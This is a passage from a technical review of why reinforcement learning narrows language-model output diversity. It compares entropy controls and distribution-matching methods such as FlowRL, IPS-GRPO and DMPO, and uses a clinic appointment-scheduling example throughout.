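Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that coverage falls but blame training that continues on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem in one of eight tries, and its true success rate is about one in eight, its pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further updates on that problem can't raise pass@256, but they still concentrate the policy. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. These are its average scores on two harder benchmarks:

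| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 passes reduced coverage by 4.6 points and barely improved accuracy, so stopping early would have been better. But the first five passes had already reduced coverage by 4.5 points, so overtraining in this sense accounts for about half the loss. Some problems are also less settled than the argument from one success in eight implies. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% will occasionally produce a success in eight tries, but its pass@256 is only 72%.

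More importantly, they found that some problems the base model failed in all 256 tries became solvable during training. Average coverage fell because the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. When Yuan and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. A fall in average pass@k therefore doesn't prove that training made no new problems solvable.

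Standard GRPO can't learn from such problems, because eight failures give eight advantages of zero. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by adding a stronger teacher model. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model being trained on the teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or beyond that model's limit, then continued with GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The new solutions probably came from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model lets a smaller one solve more problems.

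*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports expansion without a teacher, after much longer training than usual. It found that the trained models beat their base models over a wide range of k, including on tasks where the base models failed regardless of the number of attempts. The gains depended strongly on the base model's initial competence and the length of training.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports an even clearer case. On one family of synthetic programming puzzles, Qwen3-4B passed none of the full test suites in 128 tries, but it solved the entire family after reinforcement learning in stages. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested on familiar competition mathematics, so the crossover isn't universal in that domain either.

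Longer training is not a dependable remedy, though. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), simply extending one run sharply lowered its coding scores. The researchers restored stability by resetting the optimizer and making the current policy the new reference. If the policy were meant to keep a deliberate mixture of outputs, that reset would make any drift so far part of the new reference. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* also reports that the gains from prolonged training shrank after thousands of steps and performance sometimes began to fall.

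*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings by proposing that models rely too heavily on what they learned first. The researchers pretrained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then trained it with GRPO. Coverage shrank in the pretrained network but not in one that started from random weights. When GRPO concentrated on the rare digits, coverage first improved and then declined as the network forgot the common ones.

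On this account, progress on hard problems raises pass@k in an unfamiliar domain because the model has little to forget there. In a domain it already knows well, forgetting can outweigh the same progress. This account fits the puzzles and the mathematics benchmarks reasonably well, although a rare digit is only a rough proxy for a hard proof. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches the compatible practical conclusion that concentrating probability helps on easy prompts, but entropy needs to be preserved on prompts at the edge of a model's ability.

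### Preference tuning and whole answers

Preference tuning, such as RLHF, mostly applies to requests with many acceptable answers, so a loss of variety there is closer to the clinic's problem. An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on summarization and instruction following. Models trained with RLHF did better on unfamiliar inputs, but their responses to any one input were much less varied in both wording and meaning.

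West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked base models and their aligned versions, which had been through instruction and preference tuning, to produce random numbers, play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek, and write poetry. The aligned models were more predictable. They favored the number 7 when every number should have been equally likely, and in some game positions an opponent could predict their move almost perfectly.

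In these tasks, low outcome entropy is itself a failure. West and Potts also found that models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on their tasks. This is plausible if most benchmark questions have one right answer, because tending to give the most likely reply would help on those questions but hurt in the game.

The same answers also recur in models from different companies. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and used sentence embeddings to compare the meanings of models' responses. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most fell into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Switching models may therefore not give a user a new idea.

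*Artificial Hivemind* compares finished models, so it can't show how much of this sameness comes from preference tuning and how much from similar pretraining data. It also found that reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings of open-ended answers less well when people disagreed about which of two similarly good answers they preferred. If a reward model gives such answers different scores, training penalizes a mixture of them that people would have accepted.

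### Typicality bias and Verbalized Sampling

Human annotators may introduce a difference in reward themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the response's actual quality and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference policy, which stands in for familiarity. To estimate α, they used pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct. They got 0.57 with one base model as the measure of familiarity and 0.65 with another, so the bias was clearly positive in this dataset.

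Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for this biased reward is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β).

If two responses are equally good, the second factor is the same for both, and the bias raises their reference odds to the power 1 + α/β. If α is five times β, the power is 6. Then, if each day has one standard reply, a 60/40 reference split at the clinic becomes about 92/8 and a 52/48 split becomes about 62/38, while an exactly even split stays even.

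Typicality bias thus does the opposite of MARA, a reward adjustment proposed by GX-Chen and colleagues that gives higher rewards to good answers that are rare under the reference model. It also makes the loss of variety partly a data problem, so a better optimizer would only reach the lopsided optimum more reliably.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. When asked for one joke about coffee, a preference-tuned model tends to give its most likely one. Verbalized Sampling instead uses the prompt "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The most typical reply to that prompt is a list with some variety, so the model can give its most likely response and still offer several different jokes.

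In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as those from direct prompting. Across successive training stages of the Tulu 3 models, direct prompting retained only about 24% of the base model's diversity after preference tuning, while Verbalized Sampling retained about 67%. Much of the variety missing under direct prompting was therefore still in the model but had become hard to reach with an ordinary request.

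For the clinic, the developers could ask the model to list the open days with a probability for each, then have ordinary software draw one at random. If the model wrote 50% beside each day, the offers would be evenly split. But the software would be doing the randomizing, and the model might still offer Tuesday 99% of the time to anyone who asked it directly for an appointment.

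## Do entropy controls preserve a mixture or only slow its loss?

Researchers who want a model to stay varied during RLVR usually change the training, and nearly all of their methods act on token entropy. Whether such a method would help the clinic depends on which tokens it affects, and a short formula for how updates change entropy helps identify them.

### Why entropy falls when likely tokens earn rewards

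Let Δz(a) be the change that one update makes to token a's logit. Cui and colleagues show that a small update changes a softmax policy's entropy by

ΔH ≈ − Cov( log π(a), Δz(a) ),

where Cov is the covariance over tokens, weighted by their probability. Raising one logit changes entropy at a rate of −π(a)(log π(a) + H). Adding up the effects of all the logit changes gives −Σ π(a)(log π(a) + H)Δz(a), and because the average of log π(a) is −H, this sum is minus the covariance.

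Suppose the clinic's model chooses "Tuesday" with 90% probability and "Thursday" with 10%, so its entropy is 0.325 nats. If an update raises Tuesday's logit by 0.1, the covariance is 0.020 and entropy falls to about 0.306. Raising Thursday's logit instead increases entropy by about the same amount. At 50/50, the two log-probabilities are equal, so the covariance is zero for any update. Entropy is therefore least sensitive to drift at the split the clinic wants, and moving from there to 60/40 lowers entropy by only 0.02 nats.

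*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) uses the approximation to predict entropy changes between training checkpoints of two Qwen2.5 models. It predicted the direction of the change correctly in 42 of 44 cases, and its median error in the size of the change was about 13%.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a test for individual tokens. It gives a token with probability p the score S = p(H + log p). Raising only that token's logit lowers entropy if S is positive, which happens when p is above e^(−H). If the clinic's model offers Tuesday 50% of the time, Thursday 30% and a closed day 20%, the threshold is 36%, so raising Tuesday's logit would lower entropy and raising Thursday's would increase it.

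A GRPO step changes every logit, so whether entropy rises or falls depends on whether the sampled token's score is above or below the policy's average score. In this example, rewarding Tuesday lowers entropy by 0.12 per unit of step size, rewarding Thursday raises it by 0.10, and penalizing the closed day lowers it by 0.16. The clinic would want the policy to stop offering closed days but keep offering Thursdays, and a token-entropy curve combines the two losses without distinguishing them.

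If every sampled token had the same advantage, these effects would cancel on average. Entropy falls because more probable tokens also tend to have higher advantages.

### Entropy bonuses and runaway entropy

An entropy bonus with a fixed coefficient sets how strongly the objective rewards entropy, but the resulting level of entropy can be hard to control. When Cui and colleagues tried four coefficients, 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than the baselines. A KL penalty toward the reference policy also stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy.

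Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem over a longer run in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. With a coefficient of 0.01, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and responses became much longer and increasingly unconstrained. The best checkpoint had higher average accuracy than plain GRPO (47.8% against 45.5%), but it solved fewer AIME 2024 problems within 32 tries (50.1% against 59.8%). The extra entropy apparently went into text that didn't help the model find more solutions.

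The adaptive bonus that Jin and colleagues tested adjusts its weight to keep average token entropy above a minimum. It does not determine where in the text that entropy occurs.

### Giving rare tokens more room to grow

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, widens the clipping band from 0.8–1.2 to 0.8–1.28, a change called clip-higher. Rare tokens reach the limits most often, so a looser upper limit lets through more updates that raise entropy, and a looser lower limit lets through more that reduce it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in training on math problems, entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

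*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every token's probability stays inside the band, one batch can lower entropy by at most 20% or raise it by at most 28%. This limits how fast entropy can collapse but doesn't prevent collapse, since ten batches that each lose 20% would leave about 11% of the original entropy.

The wider band doesn't push two good outcomes toward balance either. If the clinic's model is split 50/50 and a batch happens to favor Tuesday, the old limit lets Tuesday's probability rise to 60%, and the new one lets it rise to 64%.

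Clip-higher is also sensitive to software details. Many training systems round log-probabilities to a 16-bit format called bfloat16, and Petrenko and colleagues prove that this makes the computed probability ratios too high on average. Rewarded tokens then hit the upper limit too early and penalized tokens hit the lower one too late, which works against DAPO's higher upper limit. After they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy in a DAPO run rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Clip-higher has no effect when training makes only one update per batch, because the ratio is then always 1.

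### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Cui and colleagues act on covariance more directly. For each token in a batch, they multiply how far its log-probability is above the batch average by how far its advantage is above the batch average. A few tokens have very large products. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, while the average over all tokens was 0.003.

Clip-Cov randomly picks some of the tokens with values between 1 and 5, about 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest values and penalizes any change from the policy that generated the batch. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks improved most on the larger model:

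| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When the baseline's entropy had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. But neither KL-Cov nor Clip-Cov keeps entropy constant. Clip-Cov removes only some of the updates that lower it, and KL-Cov does not penalize slow drift because its comparison policy changes with every batch.

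They also probably act on different tokens than the usual explanation suggests. Cui and colleagues emphasize likely tokens that earn rewards. But a token's log-probability can't be above zero, so it can exceed the batch average by no more than the average token entropy. In groups of eight, the advantage is at most about 2.65, and Jin and colleagues measured a starting entropy of 0.37 nats for a similar model. A rewarded token's covariance can therefore reach only about 0.98, just below Clip-Cov's range, so the extreme values must come mostly from unlikely tokens in wrong answers. This is consistent with Yu and colleagues' 7B GRPO run, where the top 1% of values made up 92% of the positive covariance in failed responses but only 10% in successful ones.

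So Clip-Cov would probably do nothing directly for the clinic. At 90/10, with one wrong answer in eight, a correct "Tuesday" has a value of about 0.1 and a correct "Thursday" has a negative value, both far outside the range Clip-Cov acts on.

Clip-Cov can also fail badly. In Yu and colleagues' 7B run, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Responses ran up to the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. With nearly every answer wrong, GRPO had almost no signal to learn from, so the run didn't recover. This was a single run. Clip-Cov worked better for the search agent in *What Broke & Why*, whose entropy collapsed in the first version and exploded in the next two. Clip-higher alone didn't fix the problem, but with Clip-Cov the swings gradually shrank.

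### Holding average entropy at a target

Petrenko and colleagues propose two controllers that try to keep average token entropy at its starting level. ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper limit between 1.2 and 1.32, raising it when entropy is too low and reducing it when entropy is too high. REPO changes each token's advantage:

new advantage = A − β × (log π(a) + H).

The term in brackets is positive for likely tokens and negative for rare ones, so a positive β favors rare tokens. After each iteration, a controller doubles the strength of this correction if entropy is below the target and halves it if entropy is above the target. If entropy stays too high, the correction changes sign and favors likely tokens.

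At 90/10, REPO gives "Thursday" a larger advantage than "Tuesday", which should help restore the mixture. But in REPO-R, the version used in the main experiments, β is proportional to the size of the original advantage, so the correction disappears when all eight answers are correct. When one of the eight offers a closed day, the correction only weakens GRPO's average drift toward Tuesday. With closed days at 1% and the strongest correction the researchers allowed, the drift falls from about 0.26η to about 0.20η, where η is the learning rate.

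In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead try to keep average entropy from falling below a target. When it does, their method gives more weight to the rarest tokens in correct answers and, in one version, less weight to the rarest tokens in wrong ones. Above the target, training returns to ordinary GRPO. Their analysis predicts that a small change in these token weights is enough to make falling entropy rise, especially with long responses. With 7B models, they kept entropy near the target for over 5,000 steps, and average accuracy on two years of AIME problems was 4 to 8% higher than with DAPO and other methods.

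### How an entropy target can miss a lost outcome

These targets all average entropy over many tokens, so a loss at one token can cancel a gain at another. Suppose the clinic's reply is 100 tokens long. One token determines the day, two others each determine which of two equivalent phrases appears, and the rest are fixed.

| | Day | Each choice of phrase | Average token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
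| Before | 50/50 (1.00 bit) | 89/11 (0.50 bits) | 0.020 bits |
| After | 99/1 (0.08 bits) | 62/38 (0.96 bits) | 0.020 bits |

The model has almost stopped offering Thursday, but a controller that measures average token entropy would not correct this. If the phrases became even more varied, REPO's correction could change sign and favor Tuesday. In a reasoning trace of 4,000 tokens, the entire day choice would contribute only 0.00025 bits to the average, far less than the average normally varies between batches.

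A policy can also meet an entropy target by spreading probability over wrong answers. Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failed responses than in successful ones at all 12 endpoints they compared. For the clinic, keeping entropy in failures could be harmful, because failures are what make the probabilities of two equally rewarded days diverge.

To see what happened to the solutions themselves, Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct answers by mathematical strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of their entropy. Every trained model they could measure had lost some:

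| Training method | Strategies kept, 3B model | Strategies kept, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| DAPO | 91.1% | 88.8% |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0% | 93.5%, before the run failed |
| KL-Cov | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| GTPO | 83.7% | 85.9% |

These percentages can make a loss look smaller than it is. If two strategies start at 50/50, a shift to about 68/32 still keeps 93.5% of the effective number. The covariance methods kept more than GRPO at both sizes, while DAPO kept slightly less, although its wider clipping band is meant to encourage variety. GTPO, another GRPO variant, drove token entropy close to zero early in training but still kept about 84 to 86% of the strategies. With one run per method and a model judging which solutions were valid, the small differences may well be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for GTPO's result, which suggests that token entropy can exaggerate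 a loss of outcomes as well as hide one.

### Balancing each update

Xu and colleagues' method, on-policy entropy flow optimization (OPEFO), aims for no net change in entropy from each batch. It predicts every token's effect on entropy and adds up the increases, U, and the decreases, D. It then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering updates by 1 − λ, where

λ = (D − U) / (D + U).

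If D is 3 and U is 1, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. OPEFO therefore holds the predicted rate of change at zero. It has no target level to return to, so small prediction errors could add up. It would also count a batch as balanced if Thursday's loss offset a gain in varied phrasing.

Xu and colleagues compared OPEFO with most of the other controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Average accuracy covers six mathematics benchmarks.

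| Method | Average accuracy | AIME 2024 solved within 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Clip-higher | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 62.4% |

OPEFO did best, but two thirds of its gain over standard GRPO came from making only one update per batch. GRPO with only that change still suffered entropy collapse, but it solved more AIME problems within 32 tries than clip-higher, Clip-Cov or KL-Cov. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, and OPEFO's lead over single-update GRPO is about a third of a problem.

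The evidence that λ has to adapt is also weaker than Xu and colleagues suggest. A fixed λ of 0.001 scored 49.8%, slightly below the 50.1% for single-update GRPO. They report an improvement over that baseline, but the figure they use for it, 45.5%, is the score of GRPO with eight updates.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent that could make up to 75 rounds of tool calls, and intervened only after entropy collapsed, which they defined as a sustained fall in entropy together with a plateau in reward. They then restored the model and optimizer from a checkpoint before the collapse and continued with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. They didn't use the stronger bonus from the start because the agent already explores widely early in training, and more pressure to explore could stop it from building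 on what works.

A checkpoint preserves the probability of each outcome, which an entropy target doesn't, although nothing holds those probabilities constant between checkpoints. The clinic could use one to recover its original split. Average token entropy would be a poor trigger for going back, since losing Thursday would barely change it. The developers would instead have to count how often each day was offered and restore the checkpoint when the split left an acceptable range. They would also have to change the later training, or the same drift could start again.

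### Does preserving entropy improve performance?

Petrenko and colleagues make the fullest case that entropy controls preserve a mixture. They trained Qwen3 models on competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents complete everyday tasks by operating apps. Models trained with GRPO lost nearly 90% of their entropy, while those trained with REPO and ADAPO kept theirs steady. REPO also scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO higher than DAPO. Across checkpoints, a model's total entropy over training was positively correlated with its test accuracy. The correlation was stronger on AppWorld, and the researchers suspect this is because Qwen3 had already seen so much similar mathematics that it had less left to explore there.

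However, their argument is about entropy during learning and gives little reason to keep a mixture once learning is over. They found that runs with similar entropy for most of training performed about equally well even if their entropy differed in the final steps. Their best AppWorld scores, 79% on the normal test set and 71% on the harder one, came from making one update per batch at the higher numerical precision, with no explicit entropy control.

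Other results cast doubt on a simple link between entropy and accuracy. Wang and colleagues masked updates with extreme scores in wrong answers, which kept entropy higher and raised a 14B model's accuracy on held-out problems from 53.0% to as much as 61.9%. But Cui and colleagues saw no relationship between performance and the level of entropy their methods produced, and Yu and colleagues found no consistent ranking across six training methods. More entropy probably helps when a model still has something to find, but the best amount depends on the task and the training method.

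The strongest practical argument for entropy control comes from a test of sequential learning. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or AppWorld, then continued training the best checkpoint on the other task. Averaged over three runs, the model trained with GRPO did much worse in the second stage than the models trained with DAPO and REPO, whichever task came first. Its policy had become so narrow that it explored too little to learn the new task well.

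This is good evidence that preserving entropy keeps a model trainable, but the test didn't track whether the model kept a chosen split between outcomes. REPO also sets its target to the entropy measured in the first iteration of training. If the controller restarts for a second task, its target will be whatever entropy the first task left, even if the model has already stopped offering Thursday.

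## Can training aim at a distribution instead of a maximum?

Entropy controls keep expected reward as the goal and are meant to limit its side effects. Several other methods change the goal so that the best policy is itself a mixture. Whether one of them would suit the clinic depends on which mixture it targets and how strongly it corrects a policy that has drifted from that mixture.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

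A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. Bengio, Jain and colleagues developed the idea in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), with drug discovery in mind. Laboratories test candidate molecules in large batches, and the score used to select them is only a rough guide to what will work, so a varied batch of good candidates is more useful than many copies of the top-scoring molecule.

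The method models the step-by-step construction of an outcome as water flowing through a network of pipes. At each finished outcome, an amount equal to its reward drains away, and at every earlier point, inflow must equal outflow. The policy takes each branch with a probability equal to that branch's share of the flow, so it reaches outcome x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the rewards. If Tuesday has a reward of 1 and Thursday has a reward of 0.9, 1.9 units enter the network, and the policy chooses Tuesday about 53% of the time and Thursday about 47%. A neural network learns the flows by reducing the squared difference between log inflow and log outflow, so any departure from this split raises the loss.

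Flows are useful when several routes lead to the same outcome, as when a model can add a molecule's atoms in different orders. Bengio and colleagues prove that a sampler that treats each route separately produces each outcome with probability proportional to its reward times its number of routes. If two molecules earn the same reward but one has six routes and the other has two, that sampler produces the first 75% of the time, while a GFlowNet merges the routes and produces each molecule half the time.

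Text has no merging routes, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. With equal rewards, a GFlowNet over texts would therefore favor whichever day has more wordings, just as an entropy bonus over complete texts does. To get an even split between days, the developers would have to define the outcome as the day rather than the text.

### FlowRL

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted the method to language-model reasoning. Their target is

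π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(β r̂(y)),

where r̂ is the reward normalized within its group, as in GRPO. They set β to 15. Here β multiplies the reward, so a larger value makes the target sharper.

Apart from the normalized reward, this is the same optimum that a KL penalty of strength 1/15 produces, so FlowRL aims to keep the reference's odds when both days earn the same reward. But suppose a group contains four Tuesdays that earn 1 and four Thursdays that earn 0.9. Normalization turns the gap of 0.1 into a gap of 2, and the target favors Tuesday by a factor of exp(30), or about ten trillion. FlowRL also divides log-probabilities by the length of the answer to keep gradients stable, which makes the target even sharper because the log-odds gap of 30 then applies per token. So although FlowRL aims at a distribution, that distribution is nearly the same as a maximum unless the rewards tie exactly.

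Zhu and colleagues report that a 32B model trained with FlowRL averaged 48.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With a 7B model, FlowRL led GRPO by about 3 points. GPT-4o-mini, as judge, rated FlowRL's solutions nearly twice as diverse as those from PPO, the most diverse of the alternatives. However, *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) later reported that GRPO outperformed FlowRL with a different 7B model, averaging 42.5% to FlowRL's 40.2%.

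### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues also aim for probabilities proportional to reward, but they keep the ordinary policy gradient and change only the reward. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward r(i) for outcome i by the outcome's probability p(i).

The result follows from the earlier rule that an outcome's logit moves at its probability times its advantage. The average adjusted reward is Σ p(k) × r(k)/p(k), which equals R, the sum of the original rewards. The logit therefore moves at

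dz(i)/dt = p(i) × ( r(i)/p(i) − R ) = r(i) − p(i)R.

This is zero for every outcome only when p(i) = r(i)/R. Sinha and colleagues prove that the policy converges to these probabilities from any starting point if training follows the exact gradient.

Suppose both days earn 1 and the clinic's model has drifted to 70/30 in favor of Tuesday. R is 2, so Tuesday's logit initially moves at 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 and Thursday's at 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. Tuesday's log-odds therefore fall at an initial rate of 0.8, and the policy returns to 51/49 in about three units of time, or roughly thirty steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

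| Split | Adjusted reward, Tuesday | Adjusted reward, Thursday | Change in log-odds per unit of time | Time to reach 51/49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 1.43 | 3.33 | −0.80 | 3.1 |
| 90/10 | 1.11 | 10 | −1.60 | 4.2 |
| 99/1 | 1.01 | 100 | −1.96 | 5.5 |

The correction gets stronger as the policy nears collapse, whereas the pull of a KL penalty gets weaker. Dividing by the probability cancels the factor p(i) that would otherwise favor the common outcome.

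### What changes when frequencies come from a group

A language model's outcome probabilities are rarely available exactly, so IPS-GRPO, the practical version, estimates them from each group of sampled answers and then runs GRPO on the adjusted rewards. If six of eight answers offer Tuesday and the other two offer Thursday, the adjusted rewards are 1.33 for Tuesday and 4 for Thursday, which give advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. Plain GRPO would give all eight answers an advantage of zero.

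But if all eight offer Tuesday, they have the same adjusted reward and there is no update. At 99/1, this happens in 92% of groups. Averaged over all groups, the log-odds fall by only about 0.05η per update, where η is the learning rate, compared with 1.96η under the exact formula. At 99.99/0.01, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a Thursday. IPS-GRPO is therefore much better at preventing a collapse than at reversing one.

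GRPO's normalization also changes where the policy settles. If Thursday earns 0.9 and a group splits 4–4, the adjusted rewards are 2 and 1.8. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages of +1 and −1, which push the policy away from Thursday. A 5–3 group with three Thursdays gives a similar push back toward it. With groups of eight, these pushes balance at about 57/43 rather than the 53/47 the theorem predicts. The balance point is the same for any Thursday reward between 0.6 and 1, so a small error in the reward model would do little harm. Larger groups come closer to the theorem's prediction.

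If every sampled answer counts as a different outcome, IPS-GRPO is identical to GRPO. Each answer then has a frequency of one eighth, so the adjustment multiplies every reward by eight, and GRPO's normalization removes the common factor. This would happen with almost any long response if the developers treated the complete text as the outcome.

### Tests on grids, hypotheses and molecules

Sinha and colleagues compared IPS-GRPO with GRPO and FlowRL on a grid with several equally good regions, where they knew the reward-proportional target distribution exactly. In two dimensions, GRPO and FlowRL each settled on one of the four best regions, while IPS-GRPO covered all four and reduced the distance from the target by about 89%, from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with sixteen such regions, the distance fell by only about 29%, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

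On the task with 35 paths to one end point and 7 to another, IPS-GRPO kept reaching both end points at similar rates, whereas GRPO had stopped reaching one of them. IPS-GRPO still settled on a few paths to each. For the clinic, that would mean splitting evenly between the days but using the same two sentences every time, which would be fine.

The strongest results come from HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model proposes hypotheses consistent with a few observations. A program can list every valid hypothesis and recognize when two answers are equivalent. Every valid answer earns a reward of 1. The table gives the share of valid hypotheses that Gemma 3 4B produced after training.

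| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

FlowRL's low coverage here may partly reflect its training target. When valid answers earn equal reward, that target preserves the reference model's preferences among them, which may already have been narrow. The comparison has no score for the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether IPS-GRPO preserved variety or added it.

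The causal-graph score also depends heavily on a safeguard. To avoid huge rewards for rare outcomes, IPS-GRPO treats any frequency below a floor as equal to the floor. With groups of eight, raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.2 increased coverage from 27.5% to 42.0%. The best score, 43.9%, came from groups of sixteen with the 0.2 floor. But this floor multiplies the rewards of all outcomes below 20% by five, so once no outcome exceeds 20%, nothing pushes them toward equal frequency. This doesn't matter for a split between two days, but it would allow considerable imbalance among twenty hypotheses.

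The evidence on molecules is weaker because Sinha and colleagues probably compared IPS-GRPO with an unusually weak REINVENT baseline. In their experiments, IPS-GRPO found 7,371 synthesizable molecules above a threshold of 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, and 1,580 above 0.85, compared with 418. On the task with restricted reactions, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 above 0.80, while REINVENT found about one. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT, it found 1,614 synthesizable molecules above 0.85, slightly more than IPS-GRPO did. On what appears to be the same restricted task, it found 5,433 above 0.80 with twice as many evaluations.

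The paper also doesn't test plain GRPO on molecules or specify which molecules count as the same outcome. If each distinct molecule is its own outcome, most batches would contain few repeats, and inverse scaling would have little effect. The improvement could then come mainly from replacing REINVENT's update with GRPO's.

### Matching a distribution within each group

Li and colleagues attribute mode collapse to the reverse KL divergence, which FlowRL also minimizes. They favor a mass-covering divergence, such as the forward KL, which heavily penalizes a policy for missing outcomes that the target includes. As GX-Chen and colleagues point out, a flexible model can match the target under either divergence, so FlowRL's very sharp target may contribute to collapse at least as much as its choice of divergence.

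DMPO (distribution-matching policy optimization) builds a target distribution over each group of sampled answers. Each answer's target share is proportional to exp(15r), where r is its reward. DMPO computes the policy's share from the answer's average log-probability per token, and adds the squared difference between the two shares to the GRPO loss. It uses the squared difference instead of the forward KL because the forward KL's gradient can explode when the policy gives an answer very little probability.

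If the clinic's two replies have the same length and reward, this extra term is smallest when they are equally likely, so it restores an even split as long as both appear in the group. But averaging over tokens makes the correction tiny. Suppose the replies are 100 tokens long, the policy is split 90/10, and a group contains seven Tuesday replies and one Thursday reply. The target share for each of the eight replies is 12.5%, and the policy's computed share for the Thursday reply is already 12.3%, so there is almost no error to correct.

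Li and colleagues tested DMPO on visual versions of hard optimization problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. They counted any valid solution as a success and scored quality by comparing the solution with one from a conventional solver, giving invalid solutions a zero.

| Measure | GRPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one try | 55.7% | 61.9% |
| Quality on one try | 38.4% | 43.1% |
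| Success within 16 tries | 96.0% | 97.9% |
| Best quality in 16 tries | 51.9% | 58.3% |
| Mathematics, average accuracy on one try | 42.5% | 44.5% |

DMPO still leads GRPO in quality after sixteen tries, so it didn't gain accuracy by giving up better solutions that GRPO could find with more tries. How much the extra tries help is uncertain, because DMPO's single-try quality is 25.9% in the repeated-tries experiment, not 43.1%. DMPO also had lower token entropy than GRPO, another sign that token entropy is a poor guide to the variety of solutions.

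The matching term alone doesn't explain the improvement. Training with it but without the GRPO loss gave a quality of 38.5%, almost the same as GRPO alone. The full method is best understood as reward maximization with a mild correction, and its optimum may differ from the distribution in the matching term.

### Rehearsing the starting model's answers

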